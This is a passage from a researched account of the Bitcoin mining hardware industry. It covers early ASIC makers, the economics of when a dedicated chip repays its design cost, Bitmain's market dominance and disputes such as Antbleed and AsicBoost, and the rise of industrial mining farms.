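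Butterfly Labs accused the FTC of overreaching and said it had been issuing refunds. It settled in February 2016, so no trial tested the allegations. The FTC obtained a judgment of $38.6 million against the company and its co-founder Sonny Vleisides, but suspended it on condition that the company paid $15,000 and Vleisides paid $4,000, because they couldn't pay more. The general manager, Darla Drake, had to surrender the cash value of all the bitcoins she had obtained with company machines. The settlement barred the company and Vleisides from taking advance payment for mining machines unless they could deliver within 30 days. This restriction would have ruled out the original 2012 sale, but it applied only to the defendants. The settlement came more than three years after the first missed delivery date, too late to restore what the customers' machines would have earned.

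### Many entrants and many failures

Specialised chips at first brought many more companies into making mining hardware. In the graphics card years, miners had strongly preferred one supplier, AMD. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* names at least 20 developers whose first mining chip appeared, or went to a foundry, between December 2012 and April 2014. Courtois and Bahack counted about a dozen makers offering machines, and Taylor counts more than 37 ASIC projects by 2017. Most of the early designers weren't established chip companies. Taylor's *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (2013) describes early adopters who organised and financed their own industry and built machines that far outperformed anything Intel, Nvidia or AMD could provide.

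Courtois and Bahack called this supply "highly centralized" because a dozen firms controlled all of it. But twelve firms with equal market shares would score 833 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, below the level that the US Department of Justice treats as even moderately concentrated, though these firms' shares were certainly not equal. Chip manufacturing was more concentrated. Bitcoin Wiki names the foundry for 12 of those 20 developers' first chips, and TSMC and GlobalFoundries made ten of the 12.

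Mining was still open to anyone willing to pay for a machine in advance. Courtois estimated that about 100,000 people were mining for profit with ASICs in spring 2014. Prepaying was a terrible deal for many of them, but it spread ownership of the machines.

Some entrants never delivered anything. The bASIC project planned to ship a 90-nanometre machine in November 2012 but ran into technical trouble. Customers cancelled their orders, and the project had shut down by the end of January 2013. DeepBit, the pool that briefly held more than half of the hashrate in 2011, offered an ASIC machine called the Reclaimer at $2,800 for 80 GH/s, according to Bitcoin Magazine (2012). By January 2013, mrb thought DeepBit had abandoned the plan. Running the largest pool evidently gave DeepBit little advantage in making hardware.

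The next group of chipmakers had more money and experience. BitFury's first chip came out in June 2013 on a 55-nanometre process. Its designer, Valery Nebesny, laid it out by hand and reused the same circuits for successive rounds of SHA-256, while most rivals built a long line of separate stages. The chip used about 800 J/TH, far less than the first ASICs. The chips could also be wired in series, which removed the need for voltage converters that made up 20 to 40 percent of a machine's cost. A large data centre company paid for the design and took the first 40,000 chips, so the best hardware of mid-2013 went to a big operator before the public could buy any.

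In Sweden, an IT consultancy and a chip designer had formed KnCMiner. In June, Bradbury (2013) reported in *A look inside KnCMiner, bitcoin mining's dark horse* that the company had just opened orders and raised its promised speeds to as much as 400 GH/s. It had a 28-nanometre chip by October. HashFast of San Francisco and CoinTerra of Austin soon followed with their own 28-nanometre chips, which were nominally a full generation ahead of BitFury's and cost less for the same hashrate. But they used more than 1,100 J/TH, and the four pieces of silicon in each package produced so much heat that the machines needed water cooling. BitFury had used its lead of several months to deploy its chips in huge numbers, so the mining difficulty had already jumped when HashFast and CoinTerra delivered. Taylor thinks this helped put both out of business.

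HashFast had also promised customers refunds in bitcoins, which became ruinous when the price rose. Courtois reports that in May 2014 it denied rumours of bankruptcy and announced that it would lay off half its staff. By that summer it was in bankruptcy proceedings. CoinTerra filed for liquidation in January 2015 with a 16-nanometre chip unfinished. KnCMiner and Spondoolies, an Israeli maker, survived the fall in bitcoin's price after 2013. Spondoolies had a 28-nanometre chip that Taylor rates as equal to BitFury's or better, but it closed in spring 2016. KnCMiner, which had reached 16 nanometres by February 2015, filed for bankruptcy in May 2016, weeks before the mining reward halved.

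ASICMiner faded without a court case. It cancelled a 65-nanometre chip and didn't release a successor to its first chip until March 2014, when BitFury and KnCMiner had already overtaken it. Bitcoin Wiki lists ASICMiner's 28-nanometre design only as a prototype. Of the three original ventures, only Avalon was still a significant maker when Taylor surveyed the industry in 2017. He named BitFury and Bitmain as the main known contenders at the most advanced process. Bitmain's first chip had come out in November 2013, ten months after Garzik's Avalon.

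## When a single-purpose chip repays its design cost

The first mining chips repaid their cost quickly, partly because they were cheap to design. Taylor and his colleagues used the mining industry as a model for working out when other kinds of computing would justify designing a dedicated chip. Since 2016 they have published on data centres filled with single-purpose chips, which they call ASIC clouds. They conclude that the size of the computing bill often matters more than how much better the chip is.

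### Designing the chip and the server together

In *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, Xie, Davidson and colleagues compare designs by total cost of ownership (TCO) divided by computing speed. TCO covers hardware, electricity, cooling and the building. They start with a small circuit that does the job once, such as a single SHA-256 hasher. Each chip holds many copies of this circuit, and the chips sit in rows on a board, each row with its own air duct and fan. The researchers' software tries different amounts of silicon per row, numbers of chips and voltages. It discards every combination that would overheat, then looks for the one with the lowest TCO relative to its speed.

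Designers choose everything at once because a single choice, such as voltage, can affect both electricity and chip costs. The energy a circuit uses per operation rises with the square of its voltage, so halving the voltage saves about three-quarters of the energy. But the circuit also runs more slowly, so the owner has to buy more silicon for the same output. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) find in *Moonwalk* that the cheapest 28-nanometre Bitcoin server runs its 72 chips at 0.46 volts, about half the normal voltage for that process.

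The group studied four workloads that make different demands on a chip. Xie and colleagues estimate these reductions in TCO for the same amount of computing:

| Workload | Main demand on the hardware | Compared with | Reduction in TCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Logic circuits, almost no memory | AMD HD 7970 GPU | 1,057-fold |
| Litecoin mining | Memory on the chip | AMD HD 7970 GPU | 155-fold |
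| Deep learning | Memory and fast links between chips | Nvidia Tesla K20X GPU | 199-fold |
| Converting video formats | Separate memory chips beside each ASIC | Intel Core i7 CPU | 8,695-fold |

These are estimates from computer models. The group laid out its own circuits for Bitcoin and for Litecoin, a rival cryptocurrency with a different hash function, and took the other two designs from published research.

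The deep learning figure is the least reliable. Nvidia launched the K20X in 2012, so the comparison was dated when the group made it. Xie and colleagues give the card's purchase price as $12,692 per trillion operations a second, but its total cost as $8,499. Total cost should include the purchase price, so one of these numbers is probably wrong. Khazraee and colleagues put the total at $17,580 for the same card, which makes the gain about 400-fold. Google's first AI chip, which was a real product, did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with Nvidia's K80.

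*Chiplet Cloud* (Peng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023), a later study from Taylor's group, simulates a system of many small chips that keeps an entire language model in on-chip memory. It estimates that the system would produce text at up to 97 times lower cost than rented GPUs, and 8.3 times lower cost than GPUs the operator had manufactured for itself. The 8.3-fold saving comes from the better design, and the remaining factor of about 12 comes from avoiding the prices that chip sellers and cloud companies charge. An operator that commissions its own chip can gain from both, but one that buys a specialised chip from another company may have to give up much of the saving.

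### The two-for-two rule

A better chip saves money only if its owner does enough computing to recover the one-time cost of designing it, which engineers call non-recurring engineering (NRE). Under the group's "two-for-two" rule of thumb, an ASIC cloud is likely to save money if the existing computation's yearly cost is at least twice the design cost and the new chip at least halves the cost of each operation.

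The arithmetic is short. Suppose an operator spends T a year on a computation, and a new chip makes it k times cheaper. The bill falls to T/k, so

yearly saving = T × (1 − 1/k)

If T is twice the design cost N, and k is 2, the saving is 2N × ½ = N. The chip has paid for itself in a year. Setting the saving equal to N for any other operator gives the improvement it needs to break even in the same time:

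k = T / (T − N)

If a chip costs $500 million to design, an operator spending $10 billion a year needs an improvement of k = 10/9.5, or about 1.05, to break even within a year, which means cutting its bill by 5 percent. At $1 billion a year it needs a twofold improvement, and at $600 million a sixfold one. An operator spending $100 million can't break even within a year, because even a chip that did the work for free would save only $100 million. It would need at least five years, but Xie and colleagues assume an ASIC server lasts for 18 months.

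Design cost therefore favours large users, but the owners of the machines don't have to be large. Fifty operators that each spend $200 million a year also have a combined bill of $10 billion. None could recover the $500 million design cost in a year alone, but a maker selling to all fifty needs only $10 million from each, or 5 percent of each operator's bill. Avalon did this on a small scale when it spread the design cost of one chip over 300 orders. How the savings are divided depends on competition between makers. If the chip halves each operator's bill, a maker with no rivals could charge each operator almost $100 million above the cost of making the machines, and the operators would still be slightly better off.

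The rule leaves out the time it takes to design a chip, during which the software may change and GPUs will improve. The group later advised aiming for an eightfold improvement. A twofold improvement would halve the bill and bring most of the saving, and the rest is mainly a margin in case the chip falls short or GPUs become twice as good before it arrives. For an operator with a very large bill, even a modest improvement can repay the design cost. Peng and colleagues put the design cost of their 7-nanometre system at $35 million, and calculate that a service costing $255 million a year would need only a 1.14-fold improvement. By the formula above, that would save about $31 million in the first year.

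### The case for older processes

Designers can also lower the barrier by spending less on the chip. *Moonwalk* has the subtitle "accelerators will use old silicon", and its main finding is that the newest manufacturing process is often a poor choice. Khazraee and colleagues added up the cost of masks, engineers, design software, licensed circuits and packaging for eight processes. These are some of their results for Bitcoin, with the break-even points for 65 and 40 nanometres worked out from their costs:

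| Process | Mask set | Total design cost | TCO per GH/s | Cheapest option once the GPU bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | $561,000 | $186 | $610,000 |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $1.2 million | $9.12 | $48 million |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | $1.8 million | $4.04 | $300 million |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $2.8 million | $2.91 | $1.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $6.5 million | $1.38 | $5.6 billion |

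Suppose the GPU bill, the cost of doing the same hashing on AMD's card at $2,320 per GH/s, is $1 billion. A 40-nanometre chip does the work for $1.7 million plus $1.8 million in design costs, or about $3.6 million in total (the component figures are rounded). A 16-nanometre chip cuts the running cost to $0.6 million, but its higher design cost brings the total to $7 million. The older chip already saves almost the entire GPU bill, so the newer one can save little more.

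Even the 250-nanometre design, on a process from the 1990s, costs about one-twelfth as much per hash as a GPU. Moving to a newer process also saves less energy than it once did. Until about 90 nanometres, each new generation ran at a much lower voltage, but after that the voltage barely fell. But the deep learning design doesn't meet the group's speed requirements on anything older than 40 nanometres, where it costs $3.3 million to develop.

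A Bitcoin chip was unusually cheap to design because it repeated one small circuit, up to 1,818 times in the 16-nanometre version. It needed no licensed memory controllers or high-speed connections, and the group's engineers needed less than ten person-months for the first stage of the design. Masks made up 88 percent of the 16-nanometre version's total design cost. A newcomer with a few million dollars could therefore design a competitive mining chip in 2013, which helps explain why so many firms tried.

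### Why mining rewarded the newest process anyway

Mining firms nevertheless went from 130 to 16 nanometres between January 2013 and mid-2015, partly because the $5.6 billion threshold is lower than it sounds. At $2,320 per GH/s, it equals 2.4 million GH/s, which a maker would reach after selling about 180 Antminer S9s.

The other reason is that miners compete for a fixed reward. A company that converts videos on a 28-nanometre chip keeps saving money whatever chips its competitors use. But a mining chip has to beat the other chips on the network, so its advantage over a GPU soon stops mattering.

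From Taylor's figures, AMD's card used about 300,000 J/TH if it drew 200 watts, while the Antminer S9 used 98, an advantage of about 3,000-fold. With the 285 watts Xie and colleagues use for the card, the advantage is 4,300-fold. Most of it came from making the chip single-purpose. Taylor puts several 28-nanometre mining chips at about 700 J/TH, some 420 times better than the AMD card, which also used a 28-nanometre process. The S9, with its 16-nanometre chips, improved on those by another factor of seven.

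By July 2017, electricity costs decided who could keep mining. Miners were earning 1,800 new bitcoins a day, worth about $2,500 each, with a combined hashrate of about 6 million TH/s. Each TH/s therefore brought in 75 cents a day before fees. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each TH/s cost 84 cents a day on a 28-nanometre machine and 12 cents on an S9. The 28-nanometre machine lost money even though it was hundreds of times more efficient than a GPU. Its owner could have kept it running a little longer by lowering the voltage.

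Chip makers had few ways to catch up without paying for a newer manufacturing process. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that hashing speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold among mining chips introduced between late 2012 and 2016. They attribute a factor of 307 to better transistors and only 1.7 to better use of them, with no gain from design in the last two years of that period. In a post for Computer Architecture Today, they call Bitcoin mining a "confined" problem, because the hash function is fixed and there is a limited number of ways to build a circuit for it. Deep learning chips were still gaining from better design at the time.

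Moving from 28 to 16 nanometres more than halves the energy per hash in Khazraee and colleagues' model. *AsicBoost* (2016) describes one of the better-known design tricks, a way to do the same hashing with fewer circuits, which improves speed by about 20 percent, a small effect by comparison. Designers may have had more room to save energy than space, since the S9's 98 J/TH is far below the 221 J/TH that the model predicts for a 16-nanometre server. But a rival could copy a good circuit, while every maker had to pay for its own masks.

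### What a leading chip costs to design now

Estimated design costs for general-purpose chips have risen much faster than the mining figures suggest. The most widely quoted estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives them as about $40 million at 28 nanometres, $217 million at 7, $416 million at 5 and up to $590 million at 3. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives the estimate for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip as $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, the work of checking the design before manufacture.

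These numbers are closer to upper limits than to typical costs. ETNews describes the IBS figures as maximums, and TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the $725 million is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse. An older article on Design & Reuse put the real cost of leading chips at $20 million to $50 million when the projected cost was $300 million, provided the designers could reuse enough existing circuits. But the type of chip can matter as much as the process, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer* cites a projection of about $1.5 billion for a complex 3-nanometre GPU.

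Chip designers must buy masks even when they reuse old designs. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at more than $10 million for 7 nanometres and close to $40 million for 3 nanometres. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) write in *The EDA Primer* that the first version of a complex chip rarely goes into production, so its designers usually have to buy masks more than once.

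The biggest buyers of computing can afford even the highest of these estimates, $725 million. An operator spending $10 billion a year would recover that amount within a year by cutting its bill by just over 7 percent. Large cloud companies are reportedly preparing to adopt 2-nanometre chips by 2027 despite a price of $30,000 per wafer, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025).

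A mining chip would cost much less than $725 million to design because it needs little besides masks. If masks still made up 88 percent of the total, a 3-nanometre mining chip would cost roughly $45 million to design, assuming the first version worked. A newcomer today would need about 35,000 orders at $1,299, the price Avalon charged for its first machines, to cover the design alone.

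## 2014 to 2020: how Bitmain came to lead the making of mining machines

Micree Zhan and Jihan Wu founded Bitmain in 2013. By 2017 it was selling about three-quarters of the world's mining machines by value, even though designing a competitive mining chip cost only a few million dollars in the mid-2010s. In September 2018 it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong and published a draft prospectus that disclosed its accounts in detail.

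Bitmain's prospectus puts its share of the world market for cryptocurrency mining hardware at 74.5 percent, according to Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018). Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* notes that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan did this research for Bitmain and measured share by sales revenue. That figure covers machines for every cryptocurrency. For Bitcoin machines alone, Bitmain claimed 77 percent in 2017, according to leaked papers examined in *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO* (2018) by BitMEX Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Morris (2018) reports that Bernstein Research, an outside firm, estimated 70 to 80 percent, so the sources roughly agree on market share. Outsiders knew much less about profits. Bernstein put Bitmain's 2017 profit at $3 billion to $4 billion, while the prospectus gives a net profit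 of $701 million.

### What the accounts show

CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO* (2018), BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* (2018) and Katherine Wu's *Bitmain-sanity* (2018) give these figures from the prospectus:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | First half of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $137 million | $278 million | $2,518 million | $2,845 million |
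| Gross profit | $72 million | $151 million | $1,213 million | $1,030 million |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 52% | 55% | 48% | 36% |
| Own mining as a share of revenue | 20.3% | 19.3% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

Bitmain earned most of its revenue from selling machines, 79 percent in 2015 and 94 percent in the first half of 2018. The number of customers rose from nearly 6,000 to more than 80,000.

Bitmain's own mining earned about $94 million in the first half of 2018. Miners worldwide received about 326,000 new bitcoins in those six months, worth almost $2 billion even at $6,000 each, near the lowest price of the period. Even if all of Bitmain's mining income had come from Bitcoin, it would have been less than 5 percent of that total. So Bitmain dominated machine making but owned only a small part of the machines in use, though it also ran the two largest pools. BitMEX Research thought Bitmain's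 retreat from mining was good for Bitcoin, because farm owners choose which pools build the blocks.

Bitmain's largest cost was manufacturing. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018) reports that Bitmain paid $1.5 billion in the first half of 2018 to the companies that fabricated, packaged and tested its chips, about four-fifths of its cost of sales. The company also employed 840 research engineers, roughly 30 percent of its staff.

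Bitmain wrote off $240 million of unsold stock and payments to suppliers in 2017, and another $253 million in the first half of 2018. In its prospectus, it blamed falling cryptocurrency prices, which pushed the expected selling price of some machines below their cost. BitMEX Research attributed the losses mainly to chips that failed. Either way, most of the $493 million must have gone on chips and machines Bitmain had ordered in bulk, since designing a chip and buying the masks cost only several million dollars.

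### Explanations for Bitmain's lead

Bitmain's chips were good but not far ahead of its competitors'. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* compared Bitmain's Antminer S9 with its main rivals. Canaan's only model was half as powerful as the S9 and slightly less efficient. BitFury claimed that its chips performed almost identically to the S9's, but it sold them inside complete data centres in shipping containers. Anyone who wanted just a few machines had good reason to choose the S9.

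By August 2018, Bitmain's S9 was no longer the most efficient machine on sale. It used 98 J/TH, while Innosilicon's T2 used 80 and the M10 from MicroBT, a newer rival, used 65. BitMEX Research reported that Bitmain had tried to release at least three better chips since early 2017 and that all had failed. Yet the investment firm CoinShares put Bitmain's share at about 70 percent by hashrate in June 2019, according to The Block (2019). Efficiency may explain how Bitmain got ahead, but other factors must have helped it keep its lead.

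Price mattered too. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine as fast as the S9 but with the M10's energy use of 65 J/TH, rather than the S9's 98, would save about $195 a year in electricity. The S9's price fell from an average of $1,719 in the first quarter of 2018 to $499 on Bitmain's website by late August. That $1,220 drop was worth more than six years of the electricity savings. Bitmain's defenders also argued that the S9 was more reliable than its rivals and had a steadier hashrate, which helped farm owners with thin margins plan their budgets.

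BitMEX Research calculated that Bitmain was losing 11.6 percent on each S9 at the new price. It based the production cost on Bitmain's 2017 profit margin, which implies about $557 a machine. The margin for early 2018 implies $517, which would make the loss less than 4 percent. BitMEX Research suspected that Bitmain was trying to drive out competitors, but also suggested that it might simply have had too much stock. Bitmain had $1.2 billion of unsold stock in March 2018, and acknowledged in its prospectus that it had ordered heavily because it expected strong sales. It would probably have cut its prices anyway, though the cuts would still have hurt its rivals.

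The cost of designing a chip doesn't explain why those rivals stayed small. Bitmain sold about 1.85 million S9s up to March 2018, so Khazraee and colleagues' estimate of $6.5 million for a 16-nanometre design works out at $3.50 per machine. A competitor that sold 100,000 machines would have had to recover $65 on each, which is far less than the gross profit of about $700 that Bitmain made on every S9 it sold in 2017.

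Paying for chips in bulk was a much greater obstacle than paying to design them. TSMC required payment in advance, and at the end of 2017 Bitmain had $866 million in prepayments with it, more than 130 times the estimated design cost. According to BitMEX Research's summary of the debate, Bitmain's defenders argued that rivals could deliver a few hundred thousand machines a year at best. Bitmain sold 713,000 S9s in the first quarter of 2018. At 13.5 TH/s each, those machines had a combined hash rate of about 9.6 million TH/s, more than that of the whole network in July 2017. Blockspace, a mining news outlet, later described how high sales paid for larger orders from TSMC, which led to more sales.

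Large orders were also risky, and Bitmain had little cash to protect it when the market fell. It had spent about 69 percent of its 2017 operating cash flow on Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin in August 2017, and had only $105 million in cash by March 2018. Investors put in $293 million in June 2018 and $442 million in August. Several makers had failed after the 2013 boom, but Bitmain could still raise money because investors valued it, as the market leader, at about $14 billion.

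BitMEX Research subtracted the first-quarter profit in the leaked papers from the half-year profit in the prospectus, and estimated that Bitmain lost $395 million in the second quarter of 2018. The two documents seem to measure profit differently, since the leaked papers give a 2017 profit of $1,249 million and the prospectus gives $701 million. So the loss could have been much smaller, though the fall in gross margin confirms that business had worsened sharply.

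Bitmain could also raise prices when demand was high. Bernstein found that it adjusted machine prices as bitcoin's price rose. Consistent with this, the average price of an S9 in the leaked papers rose 37 percent between 2017 and early 2018, while its implied production cost fell about 7 percent. Bitmain's pools contributed little money directly, because everything other than machine sales and its own mining brought in about 2 percent of revenue in the first half of 2018.

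### A competitor's account

David Vorick was the lead developer of Sia, a storage service with its own cryptocurrency, and ran Obelisk, a company building a machine to mine that currency. Bitmain got its own machine, the Antminer A3, to market first, so Vorick had a commercial interest in criticising Bitmain. DSHR's *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (2018) and Gerard's *From Sia* (2018) quote long passages from an essay he published in May 2018.

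Vorick estimated that Bitmain spent less than $10 million to bring the A3 to market and sold more than $20 million worth within eight minutes of announcing it. He accused the company of "flooding". By his account, Bitmain first delivered a small batch very quickly, and buyers posted videos of machines earning $800 a day. It then sold a much larger batch to people who expected similar earnings. He believed Bitmain had sold over $100 million worth of machines that could never earn back their price, even with free electricity.

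The leaked papers support part of this account. Bitmain sold 53,703 A3s in the first quarter of 2018 for $77 million, with a gross margin of 78 percent. That is below Vorick's total, so the two figures agree only if Bitmain sold many more after March. He also accused Bitmain of doing the same with machines for another currency, Dash. Bitmain sold 260,000 of these in 2017 at an average of $1,581, but the average price fell to $179 in early 2018. The fall in price alone doesn't show whether Bitmain expected it.

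Bitmain (2018) replied that Vorick's calculations were speculative. It had sold only one A3 per customer at launch and limited the size of each batch, which it said would prevent hoarding. A commenter on the post objected that Bitmain was selling up to 50 of a later machine, the Z9 mini, to each user. A reply on Bitmain's behalf said that the limit of one had applied only to the first batch. A limit per customer can spread ownership, but buyers still could not tell how many machines Bitmain was making, and one customer asked it to publish the number sold in each batch.

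Vorick's other accusation, that Bitmain interfered with Obelisk's manufacturing, has less support. People had warned Obelisk that Bitmain would stop it from manufacturing in China, so Obelisk kept its manufacturer's name secret. The manufacturer still withdrew with little explanation, which Vorick said cost more than $2 million. Bitmain answered that China had far too many suppliers for it to control a competitor's supply chain, and pointed out that Vorick had twice acknowledged in his essay that he had no evidence.

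His technical explanation of Bitmain's lead is easier to check. In his 2019 talk *ASIC design for mining*, Vorick estimated that Bitmain spent about $1,200 to build its newer S15, while a conventional design with as many chips might cost $5,000. Competitors could match Bitmain's chips and still lose much of the benefit through inefficient boards, power supplies and fans. The $1,200 is a guess, but the leaked papers imply that Bitmain built the S9, with its 189 chips, for less than half that amount.

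Vorick expected at best two or three major makers "on similar footing", because manufacturing favours companies that already produce on a large scale.

### Two disputes in 2017

A manufacturer can use firmware, the software built into a machine, to affect machines it has already sold. In April 2017 critics discovered a function in Antminer firmware that could shut the machines down remotely, and called it Antbleed. The machines contacted a Bitmain web address for instructions but didn't check that the replies came from Bitmain, so anyone who hijacked the address or intercepted the connection could shut them down, even if Bitmain had no intention of doing so.

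Brave New Coin reported critics' claim that 70 percent of Bitcoin miners were exposed. If that much hashrate had stopped at once, blocks would have taken about 33 minutes each until the difficulty fell. Nobody is known to have used the function this way, but it posed the danger that Ovezik and colleagues later described, that one maker's machines could all share the same fault.

Bitmain's *Antminer Firmware Update* (2017) said that the company had meant the feature to help owners disable stolen machines. Hosting companies had withheld Antminers from their owners, about 1,000 in Shenyang in 2014 and about 2,000 in Georgia in 2015. Bitmain said that it had never finished the feature and had shut down the test server in December 2016. It apologised and released new firmware, which owners had to install themselves. Its explanation is plausible, and the feature could be found in the firmware's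 public code, but Bitmain hadn't told its customers about it.

The other dispute concerned AsicBoost, the method of doing the same hashing with fewer circuits. SHA-256 reads data in 64-byte pieces, so it processes the first 64 bytes of an 80-byte block header, then the last 16. Part of the work on the second piece depends only on those 16 bytes. If a miner prepares several headers that differ in the first 64 bytes but share the last 16, the chip can do that part once and reuse the result.

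A miner can create such headers openly by changing the version number at the start. The covert method uses the Merkle root, whose last four bytes fall in the second piece. The miner rearranges the payments in a block until several Merkle roots end in the same four bytes, and the resulting block looks ordinary to other people.

In April 2017 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, in *BIP proposal* (2017), reported that someone had taken apart a major maker's chip and found circuits for AsicBoost. He didn't name the maker. Segregated Witness (SegWit), a proposed upgrade, would hinder the covert method by making each rearrangement of the payments take much more computation. A miner who used the method would therefore have a financial reason to oppose SegWit, and Maxwell thought this could explain some otherwise puzzling opposition.

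Maxwell estimated that the method could cut a miner's energy costs by up to 30 percent, though more likely by 20 percent, and that it could be worth $100 million a year. He assumed that the miner had half the network's hashrate and saved 30 percent, and that miners otherwise made no profit. Miners were then receiving 1,800 new bitcoins a day at roughly $1,100 each, or about $720 million a year. Half of that is $360 million, and 30 percent of that half is $108 million, so the estimate works only if miners spent everything they earned on electricity. A 20 percent saving would be worth about $72 million, and less once the cost of machines is included.

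In *Regarding Recent Allegations and Smear Campaigns*, Bitmain confirmed that its chips supported AsicBoost but said it had used the method only on Bitcoin's test network. It held the Chinese patent and could legally have used AsicBoost in its own farms in China, but said it had chosen not to for the good of Bitcoin. It also denied opposing SegWit to protect a secret advantage. It said it supported SegWit as part of an earlier agreement that also included larger blocks, and that larger blocks would themselves have made the covert method harder. Alex Mizrahi, replying to *BIP proposal* (2017), pointed out that nobody could verify Bitmain's denial. Maxwell's evidence showed only that a chip could use the method, so neither side proved its case.

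Bitmain's dominance in mining machines didn't give it control over Bitcoin's rules. SegWit took effect in August 2017 without the increase in block size that Bitmain wanted, and supporters of larger blocks moved to Bitcoin Cash. A year later, BitMEX Research estimated that Bitmain might have lost $328 million on its holdings of that currency.

### MicroBT and the fall in Bitmain's share

Yang Zuoxing, Bitmain's former director of processor design, founded its strongest challenger, MicroBT, which sells machines under the name WhatsMiner. He had left Bitmain in June 2016 after a disagreement over shares in the company. Bloomberg's *Ex-Bitmain Chip Designer Takes on Crypto's Mining Goliath* reports that he said he had helped design Bitmain's leading technology.

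Bitmain sued MicroBT over a patent, but MicroBT persuaded the Chinese authorities to cancel the patent in 2018, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Former Bitmain Hardware Designer and Founder of Rival MicroBT Accused of Embezzlement*. Bitmain had also reportedly complained to the police that Yang, MicroBT's founder, had violated its trade secrets. In late 2019 the authorities in Shenzhen arrested Yang for allegedly embezzling 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. He was running MicroBT when Blockspace interviewed him years later.

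MicroBT's head of sales said the company sold about 600,000 of its M20 machines in 2019. That December, MicroBT announced the M30S, which used 38 J/TH and outperformed the Antminers then on sale. Bitmain responded with the S19 series, and by 2020 the S19 Pro used about 30 J/TH, compared with 31 for MicroBT's M30S++ and 42 for Canaan's best model. In August 2020, BitMEX Research tested machines from Bitmain and MicroBT and found that Bitmain had a "slight edge" in efficiency but had supply problems (The Block, *Bitmain still has 'slight edge' over rival MicroBT, says BitMEX*, 2020).

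Bitmain's founders were fighting over the company at the time. The prospectus had shown Zhan owning 36 percent of the shares and Wu 20.25 percent. The fight ended in January 2021, when Wu stepped down as chairman and Zhan bought out other founding shareholders for $600 million, according to The Block's *Jihan Wu writes in coded letter that he's officially stepping down* (2021). Bitmain still hadn't listed its shares by then.

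Bitmain's share fell by all accounts, but estimates differ on how much. CoinShares put it at about 70 percent of hashrate in June 2019 and 66 percent in December. Other reports in December gave MicroBT about 40 percent of the market. The 66 and 40 percent figures add up to more than 100, so they can't both be right on the same measure. AVCJ reports that Canaan claimed 21.9 percent of the computing power sold in the first half of 2019. The market data in Canaan's prospectus came partly from a report that Canaan had paid Frost & Sullivan to write.

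In 2020 BitMEX Research estimated in *Competition Between Bitcoin Mining ASIC Manufacturers Is Heating Up* that Bitmain had 46 percent of the market and Canaan, in third place, had 12 percent. MicroBT was second, so its share was between 12 and 42 percent. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman score of at least 2,400, which is still highly concentrated but much lower than the 5,550 implied by Bitmain's 74.5 percent share alone in the prospectus. Concentration later rose again, with Bitmain holding 82 percent of the machine market in Cambridge Judge Business School's survey.

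### The same foundries behind every maker

Buyers could switch from Bitmain to MicroBT, but both companies still needed a foundry to make their chips. BitMEX Research listed four foundries in the mining business in 2018: TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and SMIC. Vorick thought only TSMC and Samsung mattered, because a competitive Bitcoin chip needed a newer process than 28 nanometres. In another talk in 2019, he counted five major machine makers but said basically all their chips came from those two foundries. MicroBT continued to depend on one of the two. TechInsights' *MicroBT Whatsminer M56S++ ASIC Miner Samsung SF3E (Formerly 3GAE) GAA Process* identifies a later WhatsMiner chip as made with Samsung's 3-nanometre process.

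A foundry could give one maker an advantage over another by finishing its chips sooner. Vorick put the normal wait for finished 16-nanometre chips at 75 to 100 days. At the growth rate Taylor found, a machine delayed by 25 days would mine about 20 percent fewer bitcoins over its lifetime. A maker could move its next design to the other foundry, but it would have to adapt the circuits to a different process and buy another set of masks, which Vorick priced at $3 million to $5 million. If TSMC and Samsung made all the chips, the concentration score for fabrication would be at least 5,000, even if they had equal shares and many more companies were designing machines.

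## 2013 to 2021: industrial farms, large pools and economic models of both

Miners could run only as many machines as their electricity supply allowed, and an ordinary house could power only a few. Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun (2016), in *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis*, grouped miners by how much power they could draw. A hobbyist had about 10 kilowatts, enough for at most seven machines. A semi-professional with a dedicated space had 50 to 250 kilowatts, enough for 30 to 150 machines. A professional used a megawatt or more and ran at least 500 machines. Professionals already controlled most of the hashrate.

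Professionals saved little on machines, since an order of 300 or more earned a discount of only about 1.5 percent. They also spent more than half of their initial budget on things other than machines, such as cooling and power distribution, compared with a fifth for a hobbyist. Their advantage was cheap electricity. Miners told Harvey-Buschel and Kisagun that 4 cents per kilowatt-hour was about the most they could accept. New York's wholesale market averaged 3.24 cents, but buying wholesale required a demand of 1 to 3 megawatts. Some power companies were also wary of miners, because badly run farms had damaged local grids.

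Cheap electricity mattered more when mining paid less. At the prices of August and September 2015, halving a miner's electricity cost raised profit by about 15 percent. If the block reward had already been cut from 25 bitcoins to 12.5, as it was in July 2016, the same saving would have raised profit by 42 percent.

### Chinese power and the farm at Ordos

China had cheap electricity and the leading machine makers. At its peak, it hosted more than 75 percent of the world's mining capacity. Society and Space attributes this share to the price of electricity.

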